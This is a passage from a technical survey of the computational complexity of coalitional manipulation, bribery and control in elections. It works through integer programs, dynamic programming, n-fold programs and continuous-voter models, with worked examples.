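Six is missing from the last list, so the coalition fails. A list can't contain more entries than the coalition's total weight plus one, however many ways there are to divide the voters. Faliszewski and colleagues use the same technique, called *dynamic programming*, for weighted bribery. They assume weights are written in unary, so that a weight of 5 takes up five symbols and the number of possible totals is at most proportional to the length of the input. In ordinary notation a weight of a trillion takes only 13 digits, but the list could have a trillion entries.

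With more candidates, the coalition records combinations of the rivals' scores. Under Borda with four candidates and a total weight of 1,000, each rival can receive between 0 and 2,000 points. Two of the scores determine the third, so there are at most about 4 million combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of candidates, so small weights help only when there are few candidates. Borda manipulation is NP-hard even when every weight is 1.

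When the weights are large, Brelsford and colleagues round each one up to a multiple of a common unit, which leaves few enough totals for dynamic programming. Their method works for any scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates in which first place is worth more than second, so it covers Borda but not veto. For any ε between 0 and 1, if the coalition can succeed, the method finds ballots that succeed with one extra voter, whose weight is ε times that of the heaviest manipulator. The running time is polynomial in the size of the election and in 1/ε.

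### Few distinct weights, or few manipulators

Counting by type works again if many manipulators have the same weight. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton, 2012) uses a variable for each combination of a weight and a ballot, which counts the manipulators of that weight who cast that ballot. For each weight, the counts must add up to the number of manipulators with that weight. The program is designed for Schulze and ranked pairs, which are based on pairwise contests, but the same variables work for scoring rules.

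For the coalition with weights 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, let x be the number of weight-3 voters who veto a, and y the number of weight-2 voters who veto a. The coalition succeeds if 3x + 2y = 6, with x at most 2 and y at most 3. The solutions are x = 2, y = 0 and x = 0, y = 3. With 1,000 manipulators, three candidates and four different weights, a program with a variable for each weight and ballot has 8 variables, while one with a variable for each manipulator and ballot has 2,000.

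The number of variables depends only on the number of candidates and the number of distinct weights, so by Lenstra's theorem the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in these two numbers together. The weights can be very large because they appear only as coefficients. The honest voters can have any number of different weights, since the program uses only their totals.

A coalition with few manipulators can try every way of dividing them among the possible votes, and with three candidates and ten manipulators there are only 1,024 ways. This is harder with many candidates, and *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems* (Yang and Guo, 2013) gives a dynamic program for that case. The program adds the rivals to the ballots one at a time and records which positions are already full on each manipulator's ballot, but not which rival is in which position. It uses the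 weights only to check whether a rival would receive more points than its gap allows.

With t manipulators and m rivals, the method takes about (m · 2^m)^(t+1) steps. For two manipulators this is roughly 8^m, ignoring polynomial factors. The obvious alternative is trying all m! ballots for one manipulator and using the greedy rule for the other. The improvement is mainly theoretical, because 8^m is smaller than m! only when there are at least 20 rivals.

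### How rare the hard elections are

Conitzer and colleagues call NP-hardness only a weak guarantee against manipulation. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, tests this for the veto rule with three candidates. He first shows that the problem can be turned back into number partitioning. The numbers to split are the manipulators' weights, plus one more for the difference between the honest vetoes against candidates a and b. A sufficiently even split gives a manipulation, so programs for partitioning numbers can find one.

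In Walsh's main experiment, each honest voter had a random weight and vetoed a random candidate, and he generated 10,000 elections for each combination of sizes. The probability that m manipulators can elect their favourite when there are n honest voters is close to 1 − ⅔ · e^(−m/√n). With 100 honest voters, ten manipulators succeed about 75 per cent of the time. The program needed very little search even when the coalition's size left its success uncertain. When a coalition is large enough to affect the result, the honest voters' veto totals usually differ so much that it is obvious whether the coalition can succeed.

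Walsh found hard elections when all the honest voters veto p and the coalition has exactly twice their weight, as in the example with weights 6 and 12. Even then, the search takes a long time only when the weights have about as many binary digits as there are manipulators. For 100 manipulators, the weights would be around 10³⁰, far more than the number of shares in any company.

One extra honest voter is enough to make these elections easy if their weight is similar to the manipulators' weights. In the small example, a voter of weight 1 who vetoes a lets the coalition 5, 3, 2, 2 succeed, with 3 + 2 against a and 5 + 2 against b. If this voter vetoes p instead, a and b together need 14 vetoes, but the coalition has only 12. Walsh's evidence comes from random elections and one rule, and he calls his explanation of why hard cases are rare a heuristic argument.

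### A test with standard software

In *An Integer Linear Programming Approach for Coalitional Weighted Manipulation under Scoring Rules*, Masucci and Silva (2014) solve manipulation problems with off-the-shelf software. They use the general program for scoring rules, with one variable per ranking. One version maximises the lead of the coalition's favourite over the closest rival.

This program assumes voters of equal weight. For weighted voters, Masucci and Silva say only that a voter of weight l counts as l voters and that the conversion is similar. If those l voters are free to cast different ballots, the program can give wrong answers. For example, it would replace a coalition with weights 5, 3, 2 and 2 with twelve voters of weight 1, let six of them veto each rival, and report a successful manipulation that the real coalition cannot carry out. A correct program must make each voter cast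 their whole weight on one ballot, using a variable for each pair of manipulator and ballot, or of weight and ballot.

The tests also use equal weights. The first is a Borda election with four candidates and 120,000 voters, of whom 30,000 are manipulators who want A to win. The software, running in R on an ordinary computer, took 2 milliseconds. But a successful manipulation is very easy to find in this election. The honest voters give A 105,000 points, B 120,000, C 135,000 and D 180,000. If all 30,000 manipulators rank the candidates A, B, C, D, then A wins with 195,000 points to 180,000 each for B and D. Since the manipulators can all cast the same ballot, their individual weights would make no difference.

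The second test uses 100 elections for each number of candidates from four to nine. Each election has 100 voters, 20 of them manipulators. No run took more than about two seconds. With nine candidates, the program that counts positions needs only 82 variables, even though there are 362,880 possible rankings.

Weighted manipulation and integer linear programming are both NP-complete, so each can be translated into the other in polynomial time. In this sense, weighted manipulation "is as difficult as solving an integer linear programming problem", as the paper's abstract claims. However, this follows from the reduction from Partition, since writing manipulation as an integer program shows only that it is at most as hard as integer programming. If the number of candidates is fixed, the claim holds only when voters can have different weights. When the weights are equal, as in Masucci and Silva's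 tests, manipulation with a fixed number of candidates takes polynomial time, so it is easier than integer programming in general unless P = NP.

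## Bribing voters when there are few candidates

A briber, unlike a coalition, must choose whose ballots to change. This choice is manageable with few candidates, because many voters then cast the same ballot. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings, so m! counts, one per ranking, describe the whole electorate however many people vote. Faliszewski and colleagues use this to write bribery under any scoring rule as an integer program.

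### Moving voters between ballots

Let n_i be the number of voters who cast ballot i, and let z(i, j) be the number of them who cast ballot j after the bribery. The variable z(i, i) counts the voters whom the briber leaves alone. The program is to

- minimise the sum of z(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j
- subject to: for every ballot i, the z(i, j) over all j add up to n_i;
- for every rival c, the sum over all i and j of (points j gives p) · z(i, j) is at least the same sum for c;
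- all variables are non-negative whole numbers.

Faliszewski and colleagues set a budget of k bribes and ask whether a solution exists. (In the published program, the sum in the first constraint runs over i instead of j, which is a misprint.)

In the six-voter Borda election from the first section, a has 8 points, b 7 and p 3, and turning two of the a, b, p ballots into p, b, a makes p a joint winner. In the program's variables, leaving out the two rankings that nobody uses before or after the bribery, this looks as follows:

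| From | to a, b, p | to a, p, b | to b, p, a | to p, b, a | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| a, p, b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b, p, a | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total after** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Each row of variables sums to the number of voters who held a given ranking before the bribery, and each column sums to the number who hold a given ranking afterward. With m candidates, the program has (m!)² variables, which is 36 for three candidates, 576 for four and 14,400 for five.

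Most of these variables are unnecessary if every bribe costs the same. The final scores depend only on the column totals, so it doesn't matter which bribed voter casts which new ballot. The program only needs to count how many voters leave each ballot and how many join each one. No more voters can leave a ballot than cast it, and the total number leaving must equal the total number joining. This takes 2 · m! variables, or 12, 48 and 240 for three, four and five candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues describe briberies this way elsewhere in the same paper, when they deal with voters who have prices.

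Under a scoring rule, bribed voters can always rank p first, as manipulators do. This leaves only (m − 1)! possible new ballots, so the integer program has 8, 30 or 144 variables in total for m = 3, 4 or 5.

Ballots that nobody casts need no variable for departures either, so the example needs only five variables. Let u, v and w be the numbers of bribed voters from a, b, p, from a, p, b and from b, p, a, and let x and y be the numbers who switch to p, a, b and to p, b, a. The program is to

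- minimise u + v + w
- subject to: 4u + 3v + w − x ≥ 5 (p catches a)
- 3u + v + 3w − y ≥ 4 (p catches b)
- x + y = u + v + w, with u ≤ 3, v ≤ 1 and w ≤ 2.

Each a, b, p voter who switches to p, b, a takes 2 points from a and gives 2 more to p, which closes 4 points of the 5-point gap between them. If the new ballot is p, a, b instead, a loses only 1 point.

No single bribe can satisfy the first constraint. Two bribes are enough, and there are three ways to choose the voters. Both can have the ballot a, b, p, or one can have that ballot and the other can have either of the remaining two ballots.

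### Counts in binary

If each of the six ballots stands for a million identical ones, the program keeps the same variables and coefficients. Only the constants change, from 5 and 4 to 5 million and 4 million, and from 3, 1 and 2 to 3 million, 1 million and 2 million. The running time of Lenstra's algorithm is polynomial in the number of digits of these constants, so bribery stays fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates for electorates given as binary counts. Faliszewski and colleagues call these electorates *succinct* and consider them especially natural when there are few candidates, because many voters must then cast identical ballots.

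The number of bribes needed doesn't grow in proportion to the number of voters, however. Two bribes among six voters would scale up to 2,000,000, but 1,500,000 are enough in the larger election. If the bribed voters all start with the ranking a, b, p, and a million of them switch to p, a, b and the rest to p, b, a, then all three candidates finish with 6,000,000 points. This is the solution of the linear relaxation, u = 3/2, multiplied by a million. The next section covers fractional numbers of voters in general.

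The same method works for any voting rule where p's victory can be written as linear inequalities in the ballot counts. Some rules need several programs, one for each way p could win.

### Prices and weights

Suppose each voter has a price and the briber has a fixed budget. Voters with the same ballot are then no longer interchangeable, because their prices may differ. The integer program could use a separate type for each combination of ballot and price, but there may be as many different prices as voters, so the number of variables would no longer be bounded by a function of m.

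Faliszewski and colleagues noticed that prices matter only when the briber chooses whom to bribe, because a bribed voter's new ballot counts like any other. If the briber wants to bribe two voters with the ballot a, b, p, they should therefore choose the two cheapest of those voters. The number of voters bribed to leave each ballot then determines the cost, and the briber can try every combination of how many voters leave and join each ballot. With n voters and m candidates, there are at most n^(2 · m!) combinations, which is polynomial in n for any fixed m. But for three candidates and 1,000 voters, the bound is already 10³⁶.

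Bribery is NP-complete when each voter approves three candidates and the number of candidates m is not fixed, so no algorithm can run in time polynomial in both n and m for every scoring rule unless P = NP. This doesn't settle whether bribery is fixed-parameter tractable in m, which requires an algorithm whose running time has an exponent of n that doesn't depend on m.

Weights make bribery harder to solve than prices do because a bribed voter keeps their weight. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that bribing weighted voters is NP-complete for every scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates, except those where all positions after the first are worth the same. Weighted manipulation is NP-complete for exactly the same rules, and their proof reduces it to weighted bribery. Each manipulator becomes an ordinary voter who ranks p last, and the briber may bribe as many voters as there were manipulators.

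The reduction must ensure that the briber cannot do better by bribing an honest voter, so it uses only elections in which each manipulator weighs at least twice as much as any honest voter. Let d be the difference in points between first and last place. Bribing an honest voter of weight w improves p's score relative to any rival by at most 2dw, because p can gain at most dw and the rival can lose at most dw. Bribing a former manipulator to move p from last place to first improves p's score by at least 2dw relative to every rival. If the briber has bribed an honest voter, at least one former manipulator is still unbribed, and bribing that manipulator instead is at least as good. So whenever a bribery succeeds, one that involves only the former manipulators succeeds too.

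When voters have both prices and weights, bribery is NP-hard even with only two candidates. The briber has to buy voters with enough total weight without exceeding the budget, which is a knapsack problem with weights that may be very large.

### Buying the cheapest voters first

The question about prices stayed open for almost ten years, until *Mixed Integer Programming with Convex/Concave Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) showed how to include individual prices in a program without adding integer variables.

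Suppose the three a, b, p voters in the example ask for 1, 4 and 9. Bribing the cheapest first, the briber pays 0, 1, 5 or 14 for none, one, two or three of them. Each additional voter costs at least as much as the one before, so the total cost is a *convex* function of the number bribed. A convex function made of straight pieces can be expressed with linear constraints and a few extra variables:

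- d₁ ≥ u − 1 and d₂ ≥ u − 2, with d₁ and d₂ non-negative
- cost ≥ u + 3d₁ + 5d₂.

Here d₁ measures how far u is past 1, and d₂ how far it is past 2. Their coefficients are 3 and 5 because the price rises by 3 at u = 1 and by 5 at u = 2. For u = 3, the smallest possible values are d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, so the cost is 3 + 6 + 5 = 14.

The constraints allow larger values of d₁ and d₂, but these only raise the cost, so they never help keep it within a budget. With falling prices, the coefficients would be negative, and the program could set d₁ and d₂ too high and compute a cost below the true one.

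The new variables do not have to be whole numbers, because once u is a whole number, the smallest allowed values of d₁ and d₂ are too. The result is a *mixed integer program*, in which only some of the variables must be integers. Lenstra's method also solves these, in time exponential only in the number of integer variables. With five candidates and 100,000 voters who all ask for different prices, the program has at most 240 integer variables and roughly 100,000 continuous ones.

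Alternatively, the program can give each voter a continuous variable between 0 and 1 for the share of that voter's price that the briber pays, and require the shares within a type to add up to the number of voters bribed from that type. When that number is whole, the cheapest solution is to pay the cheapest voters in full and the others nothing. This brings back a variable for each voter, but these variables are continuous and therefore easy to handle.

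In the example, let the a, p, b voter ask for 3 and the two b, p, a voters for 5 and 6. These are all the ways to make p a joint winner without bribing anyone unnecessarily:

| Voters bribed | New ballots | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| two from a, b, p | any that rank p first | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| one from a, b, p and the one from a, p, b | both p, a, b | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| one from a, b, p and one from b, p, a | both p, b, a | 1 + 5 = 6 |
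| the one from a, p, b and both from b, p, a | all p, b, a | 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 |

The cheapest bribery costs 4 and uses voters of two types, because the second a, b, p voter is more expensive than the a, p, b voter. A briber who chose the types before looking at the prices could pay 5 or 6.

### Which cases this closed

Bredereck and colleagues prove that priced bribery is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates under approval voting and every rule whose winner can be described by linear inequalities in the ballot counts. This includes all scoring rules, for which the only known algorithm had been the 2006 search over n^(2 · m!) combinations. They prove the same for priced control, in which an organiser pays to add or delete voters. Approval voting has one voter type for each set of candidates a voter might approve, so five candidates give 32 types instead of the 120 for rankings.

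A similar method handles weights in one special case, where an organiser adds or deletes weighted voters under approval voting and each addition or deletion costs the same. Among voters who approve the same candidates, it is best to delete the heaviest first. If three such voters have weights 9, 4 and 1, deleting one, two or three of them removes 9, 13 or 14 approvals from each of those candidates. Each deletion removes no more approvals than the one before, so the total removed is a *concave* function of the number of voters deleted. This function is on the larger side of the constraint, so the same kind of extra variables work.

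Under Borda, deleting the heaviest voters first does not always work, because deleting a voter who ranks a first, p second and b third helps p against a but hurts p against b. Under approval voting, an organiser would delete only voters who don't approve p, and each deletion either helps p against a given rival or makes no difference.

Standard solvers can handle the mixed program directly, and preliminary tests by Bredereck and colleagues suggest that this approach can be very efficient in practice.

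### When the price depends on the new ballot

Buying the cheapest voters first works only if each voter charges the same for any change. Small changes plausibly cost less, and Edith Elkind, Piotr Faliszewski and Arkadii Slinko introduced *swap bribery* in 2009 to model this. Each voter has a price for swapping each pair of candidates when they are adjacent on the ballot, and a new ballot costs the sum of the prices for all the pairs whose order it reverses.

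Suppose two voters both rank a, b, p. The first asks 1 to swap b and p and 10 to swap a and p. The second asks 4 for each swap. Moving p to second place costs 1 with the first voter and 4 with the second, but moving p to the top costs 11 and 8 respectively. Which voter is cheaper depends on how far p must move, so there is no fixed order in which to bribe them. Britta Dorn and Ildikó Schlotter had found a fixed-parameter algorithm for swap bribery, but it works only when all swaps cost the same for all voters.

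Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, solve the general case by giving up types and writing a separate block of variables for every voter. The number of variables then grows with the electorate, so Lenstra's theorem is no use. They rely instead on the regular pattern of the constraints:

```
D  D  D  ...  D
A  0  0  ...  0
0  A  0  ...  0
0  0  A  ...  0
...
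0  0  0  ...  A
```

Each column of this matrix stands for one voter's block of variables. The rows with A each involve one voter and ensure that the new ballot is valid. The rows with D link all the voters and compare the candidates' total scores. Programs with this structure are called *n-fold integer programs*, where n is the number of blocks.

Borda with three candidates is a small example. For each voter, let ab be 1 if the new ballot ranks a above b and 0 otherwise, and define ap and bp in the same way. Some combinations of values are not valid rankings, because if a is above b and b is above p, then a must be above p. A combination is valid exactly when ab − ap + bp is 0 or 1. Adding a variable t that is also 0 or 1 turns this condition into the equation ab − ap + bp − t = 0.

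A candidate's Borda score on a ballot is the number of candidates ranked below it, so a gets ab + ap points, b gets (1 − ab) + bp, and p gets (1 − ap) + (1 − bp). Over six voters, p finishes level with a or ahead if the sum of ab + 2ap + bp is at most 12, and level with b or ahead if the sum of −ab + ap + 2bp is at most 6. With the variables in the order ab, ap, bp, t, the blocks for the first three voters are:

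```
     voter 1          voter 2          voter 3
   1  2  1  0       1  2  1  0       1  2  1  0    ...   ≤ 12
  -1  1  2  0      -1  1  2  0      -1  1  2  0    ...   ≤ 6
   1 -1  1 -1       0  0  0  0       0  0  0  0    ...   = 0
   0  0  0  0       1 -1  1 -1       0  0  0  0    ...   = 0
   0  0  0  0       0  0  0  0       1 -1  1 -1    ...   = 0
```

Every voter has the same two blocks. The original ballots and prices appear only in the cost to be minimised. If a voter originally ranks a above p and asks 10 to swap them, the cost includes 10 · (1 − ap). Two voters with the same ballot can therefore have completely different prices without complicating the matrix.

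If every swap costs 1, the cheapest bribery in the six-voter election costs 3. The voter who ranks the candidates a, p, b moves p up one place, and one of the voters who rank them a, b, p moves p up two, which gives all three candidates 6 points. Two swaps are not enough, because p starts 5 points behind a and 4 behind b, and each swap that moves p up reduces this combined deficit of 9 by only 3.

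### Why this structure helps

Knop and colleagues solve their programs with an algorithm that Raymond Hemmecke, Shmuel Onn and Lyubov Romanchuk published in 2013. The algorithm starts from a solution and improves it step by step. In a bribery problem, an improvement might restore one voter's original ballot and change another's instead, which lowers the cost while keeping the same result. To find an improvement, the algorithm goes through the blocks one at a time, keeping track of the combined effect on the linking rows. This is feasible because there are few linking rows and the effects it must consider are small.

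Let r be the number of linking rows, let each block have s rows and t variables, and let Δ be the largest coefficient. The algorithm takes

Δ^O(trs + t²s) · n³ · L

steps, where L is the length of the remaining numbers in the input. The number of blocks appears only in the polynomial factor.

For general use, Knop and colleagues need more variables than the Borda example has. Each voter's block records the position of every candidate on the new ballot, which pairs have changed order and how many points each candidate gets. Auxiliary variables turn conditions such as "these two positions are different" into linear constraints. In the end r, s, t and Δ are all of order m², so the exponent is of order m⁶ log m and the running time for n voters is

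2^O(m⁶ log m) · n³.

This running time is called single-exponential because the exponent is a polynomial in m. Lenstra's method with a variable for every pair of ballots gives an exponent that contains (m!)², so the running time is double-exponential.

The n³ bound holds for scoring rules in which first place is worth at most m points, for Copeland and other rules that depend only on who wins each pairwise contest, and for a version of approval voting in which voters rank the candidates and approve some number of them from the top. The bound is n⁴ for maximin, for Bucklin (which uses the smallest k such that some candidate is among the top k on more than half of the ballots), and for a variant of Bucklin that counts only approved candidates. Some of these rules require solving many programs, but not enough to change the bounds.

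The exception is Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the voters on as many pairs of candidates as possible and elects its top candidate. The program has to compare the chosen ranking with many others, so the number of linking rows grows like m!. The exponent becomes (m!)⁶ log m, so the running time is again double-exponential in m.

Knop and colleagues combine several kinds of prices in one problem. A voter can charge a fixed fee for being approached at all, and further prices for each swap, for changing how many candidates they approve, and for joining or leaving the election. Setting some prices to zero or infinity gives the familiar problems. For example, a coalition of manipulators is a group of voters who cost nothing to bribe, while everyone else has an infinite price.

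### How much faster the new algorithms are

The following table compares the algorithms with earlier results. "Slow polynomial" means that the running time is polynomial for a fixed number of candidates, but the exponent of n grows with that number.

| Problem | Previous result | With n-fold programs |
|---|---|---|
| One price per voter, approval voting | double-exponential | single-exponential |
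| Swap bribery, approval voting | double-exponential, and only if all swaps cost the same | single-exponential, any prices |
| Swaps that only move p up, under Borda, Copeland or maximin | slow polynomial, or approximate for some kinds of prices | single-exponential |
| Swaps and changes to the number of approvals together | NP-hard, with no fixed-parameter algorithm | single-exponential |
| One price per voter, Kemeny | slow polynomial | double-exponential |

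Knop and colleagues also list Borda manipulation among the problems they improve from double-exponential to single-exponential time. But the position-counting method in the section on Borda already gave a single-exponential algorithm, with an exponent of order m², compared with m⁶ for theirs (up to logarithmic factors).

For bribery, the comparison depends on the number of candidates and on the prices. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the exponents are:

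| Candidates | One variable per pair of ballots, (m!)² | Departures and arrivals, 2 · m! | n-fold, m⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,400 | 240 | 15,625 |
| 6 | 518,400 | 1,440 | 46,656 |
| 8 | 1.6 billion | 80,640 | 262,144 |
| 9 | 132 billion | 725,760 | 531,441 |
| 10 | 13 trillion | 7.3 million | 1 million |

When each voter has a single price, the mixed program with departures and arrivals therefore has the smaller exponent for up to eight candidates, and the n-fold program does for nine or more. The n-fold program is also the only one of the three that can handle a different price for every swap and every voter. As with Lenstra's theorem, these are worst-case guarantees and don't predict running times in practice.

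The n-fold method also scales poorly to large electorates because it needs one block per voter. The factor n³ in its running time is 10¹⁸ for a million voters. If the input gives only a count for each ballot, the running time is not polynomial in the input length. The program of Faliszewski and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because the counts appear in it only as constants.

The structure also does not help when voters have weights, because the linking rows would have to multiply each voter's points by that voter's weight, which could make the coefficients very large. Knop and colleagues show that a single linking row with such coefficients can express *Subset Sum*, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given target.

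Other researchers have since found faster algorithms for n-fold programs, partly by building on this work. Early experiments by Kateřina Altmanová, Knop and Koutecký suggest that methods based on repeated improvement could become practical.

### Party-list elections

In a parliamentary election with party lists, each voter supports one party, and the parties receive seats in proportion to their votes. A briber may want a party to win a certain number of seats. Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tamper with a Parliament*, show that with a single district this problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of parties, without an integer program. Their algorithm gives the favoured party as many extra votes as the budget allows, then uses dynamic programming to choose which other parties lose them. They cite earlier work by Güney, who wrote a mixed integer program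 for the D'Hondt method of allocating seats and found that Turkish parliamentary elections, which have many districts, are susceptible to such campaigns.

Having few parties does help an organiser who can add or remove parties. Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition Tactics*, study organisers who want a coalition of parties to reach a given share of the votes. Most versions of the problem are W[1]-hard or W[2]-hard when the parameter is the number of parties added or removed. But if the total number of parties is small, the organiser can try every set. With ten parties there are at most 1,024 sets, and counting the votes for each is quick.

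## Bribery and manipulation when voters can be divided

In the six-voter Borda election, a briber has to change two ballots, a third of the electorate, to make p a joint winner. As the previous section showed, changing a quarter is enough when each voter stands for a million identical ones. The briber therefore has to change a larger share of the ballots when voters can't be divided, and this indivisibility may also be why many briberies are hard to compute.

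In *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) study bribery with divisible voters. They treat the electorate as a continuous mass divided into types, where voters of one type have the same ballot and the same prices. The briber can move any fraction of a type to a new ballot and pays in proportion. This model is the limit of copying an election more and more times and measuring the cost per voter. The succinct electorates in the previous section, by contrast, still consist of whole voters.

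### When only a few new ballots are possible

In *shift bribery*, the briber pays voters to move p up some number of places without changing the order of the other candidates, so each type has at most m possible ballots. When an organiser deletes voters instead, each part of a type is either kept or deleted. Under a scoring rule, p wins if the scores satisfy m − 1 linear inequalities, so an ordinary linear program with a variable for each type and possible ballot solves both problems. With 50 types and ten candidates, shift bribery takes at most 500 variables. When voters cannot be divided, both problems are NP-hard under Borda.

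Swap bribery under Borda also reduces to this small program if every swap costs the same for every voter. Swapping two rivals gains p one point on one of them and loses it one point to the other. Moving p up one place on any ballot where it isn't yet first gains at least one point on every rival. The briber therefore never needs to swap two rivals, because they can move p up instead until p is first on every ballot and has won.

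Koutecký and colleagues make this exchange one ballot at a time. This fails on ballots where p is already first, because swapping two rivals below p still helps p against one of them. The briber has to spend the money for that swap on a different ballot, so the argument works only if all voters charge the same.

### One variable for every ballot

In priced bribery, a voter who has been paid will cast any ballot, so there are m! possibilities for each type. Let μ_i be the mass of type i, q_i its price, and x(i, r) the mass of type i that ends up casting ballot r. The program is to

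- minimise the sum of q_i · x(i, r) over all types i and all ballots r other than type i's original ballot
- subject to: for every type i, the x(i, r) over all ballots r add up to μ_i;
- for every rival c, the sum of (points r gives p − points r gives c) · x(i, r) is at least 0;
- no variable is negative.

With 50 types and ten candidates, this program has 181 million variables but only 59 constraints. A linear program always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints, so this one has an optimal solution with at most 59 non-zero variables. Programs in which each variable stands for a complete choice, such as a whole ballot, are called *configuration programs*.

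A solver can start with a few ballots, solve the small program, and then look for the ballot most worth adding, a search called the *pricing problem*. The solution gives each rival c a weight, which is the extra cost if p had to gain one more point on c. A new ballot's value for a given voter is the sum, over all rivals, of the points it gains p on that rival times the rival's weight. If this value exceeds the voter's price, adding the ballot lowers the total cost. If the solution already bribes everyone of that type, the new ballot's value must also exceed that of the ballot they were given. When no ballot passes this test, the solution is optimal for the full program.

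Under a scoring rule, sorting finds the best ballot. It ranks p first, as in the earlier programs, and then the rivals from the smallest weight to the largest, because each place has fixed points and the rivals with the largest weights should get the fewest. The price is the same whatever the new ballot is, so it doesn't affect the order.

In the six-voter election, p starts 5 points behind a and 4 behind b, and each voter charges 1. If the small program contains only the original ballots and p, b, a, its cheapest solution bribes two a, b, p voters to cast p, b, a, at a cost of 2. This puts p ahead of a but only level with b, so the weights are 0 for a and ½ for b. Sorting the rivals by weight gives the ballot p, a, b. Switching an a, b, p voter to this ballot gains p 3 points on each rival, which is worth 3 · ½ = 1½, more than the price of 1. Adding the ballot lowers the cost to 1½, and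 both weights become 1/6. Both orders of the rivals are now equally good, and each ballot is worth exactly 1, so the search stops.

Adding ballots one at a time might take a very large number of rounds. To guarantee polynomial time, Koutecký and colleagues solve the dual program, whose variables are the weights and which has one constraint for each pair of type and ballot. The *ellipsoid method* can solve a program with exponentially many constraints if a fast procedure can find a constraint that a proposed solution violates. Here that procedure solves the same pricing problem, and it needs to run only polynomially many times. Priced bribery can therefore be solved in polynomial time in the continuous model for every scoring rule and any number of candidates.

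The resulting solution uses one ballot per type and at most m − 1 more in total. If each type consists of a whole number of voters, the solution divides at most m − 1 of them, however large the electorate is. In the example, it divides one a, b, p voter and leaves half of that voter's vote on the old ballot. Removing these fractions can still be NP-hard, because it may require changing many other ballots.

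### What becomes easy and what stays hard

This table shows the complexity first for whole voters and then for a continuous mass. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means at least NP-hard.

| Rule | One price per voter | Shifting p up | Deleting voters | Swaps, all at the same price | Swaps, any prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | hard → easy | hard → easy | hard → easy | hard → easy | hard → hard |
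| k-approval | hard → easy | easy → easy | hard → easy | easy → easy | hard → hard unless k is fixed |
| Condorcet (p must not lose any pairwise contest) | hard → easy | hard → easy | hard → easy | hard → easy | hard → open |
| Bucklin | hard → open | easy → easy | hard → easy | open → open | hard → open |
| Kemeny | hard → hard | hard → hard | hard → hard | hard → hard | hard → hard |

When voters cannot be divided, some k-approval problems are hard only if k is large enough. For example, priced bribery becomes hard at k = 3.

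For swap bribery under k-approval, only the set of approved candidates affects the result. The cheapest ballot that approves a given set keeps the voter's original order within the set and among the remaining candidates. With ten candidates and k = 2, that leaves 45 ballots to consider for each voter type instead of 3,628,800. The problem is easy for any fixed k, but the exponent in the running time grows with k.

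Some price structures make the pricing problem easy for every k. Suppose that swapping the candidates originally in places i and j, with i above j, costs aᵢ + bⱼ. For instance, a voter might charge a lot to demote a favourite and little to rearrange the bottom of the ballot. The problem is then to choose the k candidates to approve, which a dynamic program can do by going down the original ballot and tracking only the number approved so far. An approved candidate adds its b to the cost once for each unapproved candidate above it, and an unapproved candidate adds its a once for each approved candidate below it.

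When voters cannot be divided, the same problem is NP-complete for every fixed k ≥ 2, even if each a is 0 or 1 and each b is 1 or 2, so the hardness comes entirely from this restriction.

Finding the winner under Kemeny's rule is hard, and dividing voters does not make this easier. Copying every voter doesn't change who wins, so an ordinary election is a special case of a continuous one. Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest adjacent swaps to beat every rival in pairwise contests, and Young's rule elects the one who needs the fewest voters deleted. Finding these winners is hard with whole voters but easy with a continuous mass of voters, because it amounts to solving a swap bribery or a deletion problem.

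The smallest open case is Borda when each voter charges a single price per swap but different voters charge different prices. The briber might then benefit from paying a cheap voter who already ranks p first to rearrange the rivals. The pricing problem is to find, for given numbers y₁, …, yₙ, an ordering ρ of 1, …, n that maximises the sum of ρ(i) · yᵢ minus the number of pairs out of order. Koutecký and colleagues report that neither people nor AI systems have found a fast algorithm or a proof of hardness.

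### How a hard pricing problem makes bribery hard

Koutecký and colleagues prove that if the pricing problem is hard, then swap bribery under Borda and k-approval is hard too. They show that a fast bribery algorithm could be used to solve the pricing problem. This needs proof because a bribery algorithm might not have to solve the pricing problem at all.

They first let the briber demand that p finish at least Δ_c points ahead of each rival c. An algorithm that decides whether a given budget is enough can find the exact minimum cost by trying different budgets. Raising one Δ_c slightly and computing the cost again then gives the weight of c. In the six-voter example, requiring p to finish a tenth of a point ahead of a raises the cost of priced bribery from 1½ to 1½ + 1/60, so a has weight 1/6. With m + 1 such computations, one can recover the whole optimal solution of the dual program. (The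 proof first changes the required margins by tiny amounts, which ensures that the weights are unique.)

The bribery algorithm can therefore optimise over the set of weights that satisfy every ballot's constraint, for any choice of margins. Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver proved that an algorithm for optimising over such a set can also be used to test whether given weights belong to it, and to find a violated constraint if they do not. This test is the pricing problem, so if pricing is NP-hard, bribery has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

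The proof returns to ordinary elections, where p only has to tie for first place, by replacing the margins with extra voters who cannot be bribed. Under Borda, it replaces a required lead of Δ over c with two groups of voters, each of mass Δ/m. The first group ranks c first, p second, and then the remaining candidates in some order. The second ranks c first, then the remaining candidates in the reverse order, and p last. Together, these ballots give c Δ more points than p and leave p level with all the other candidates.

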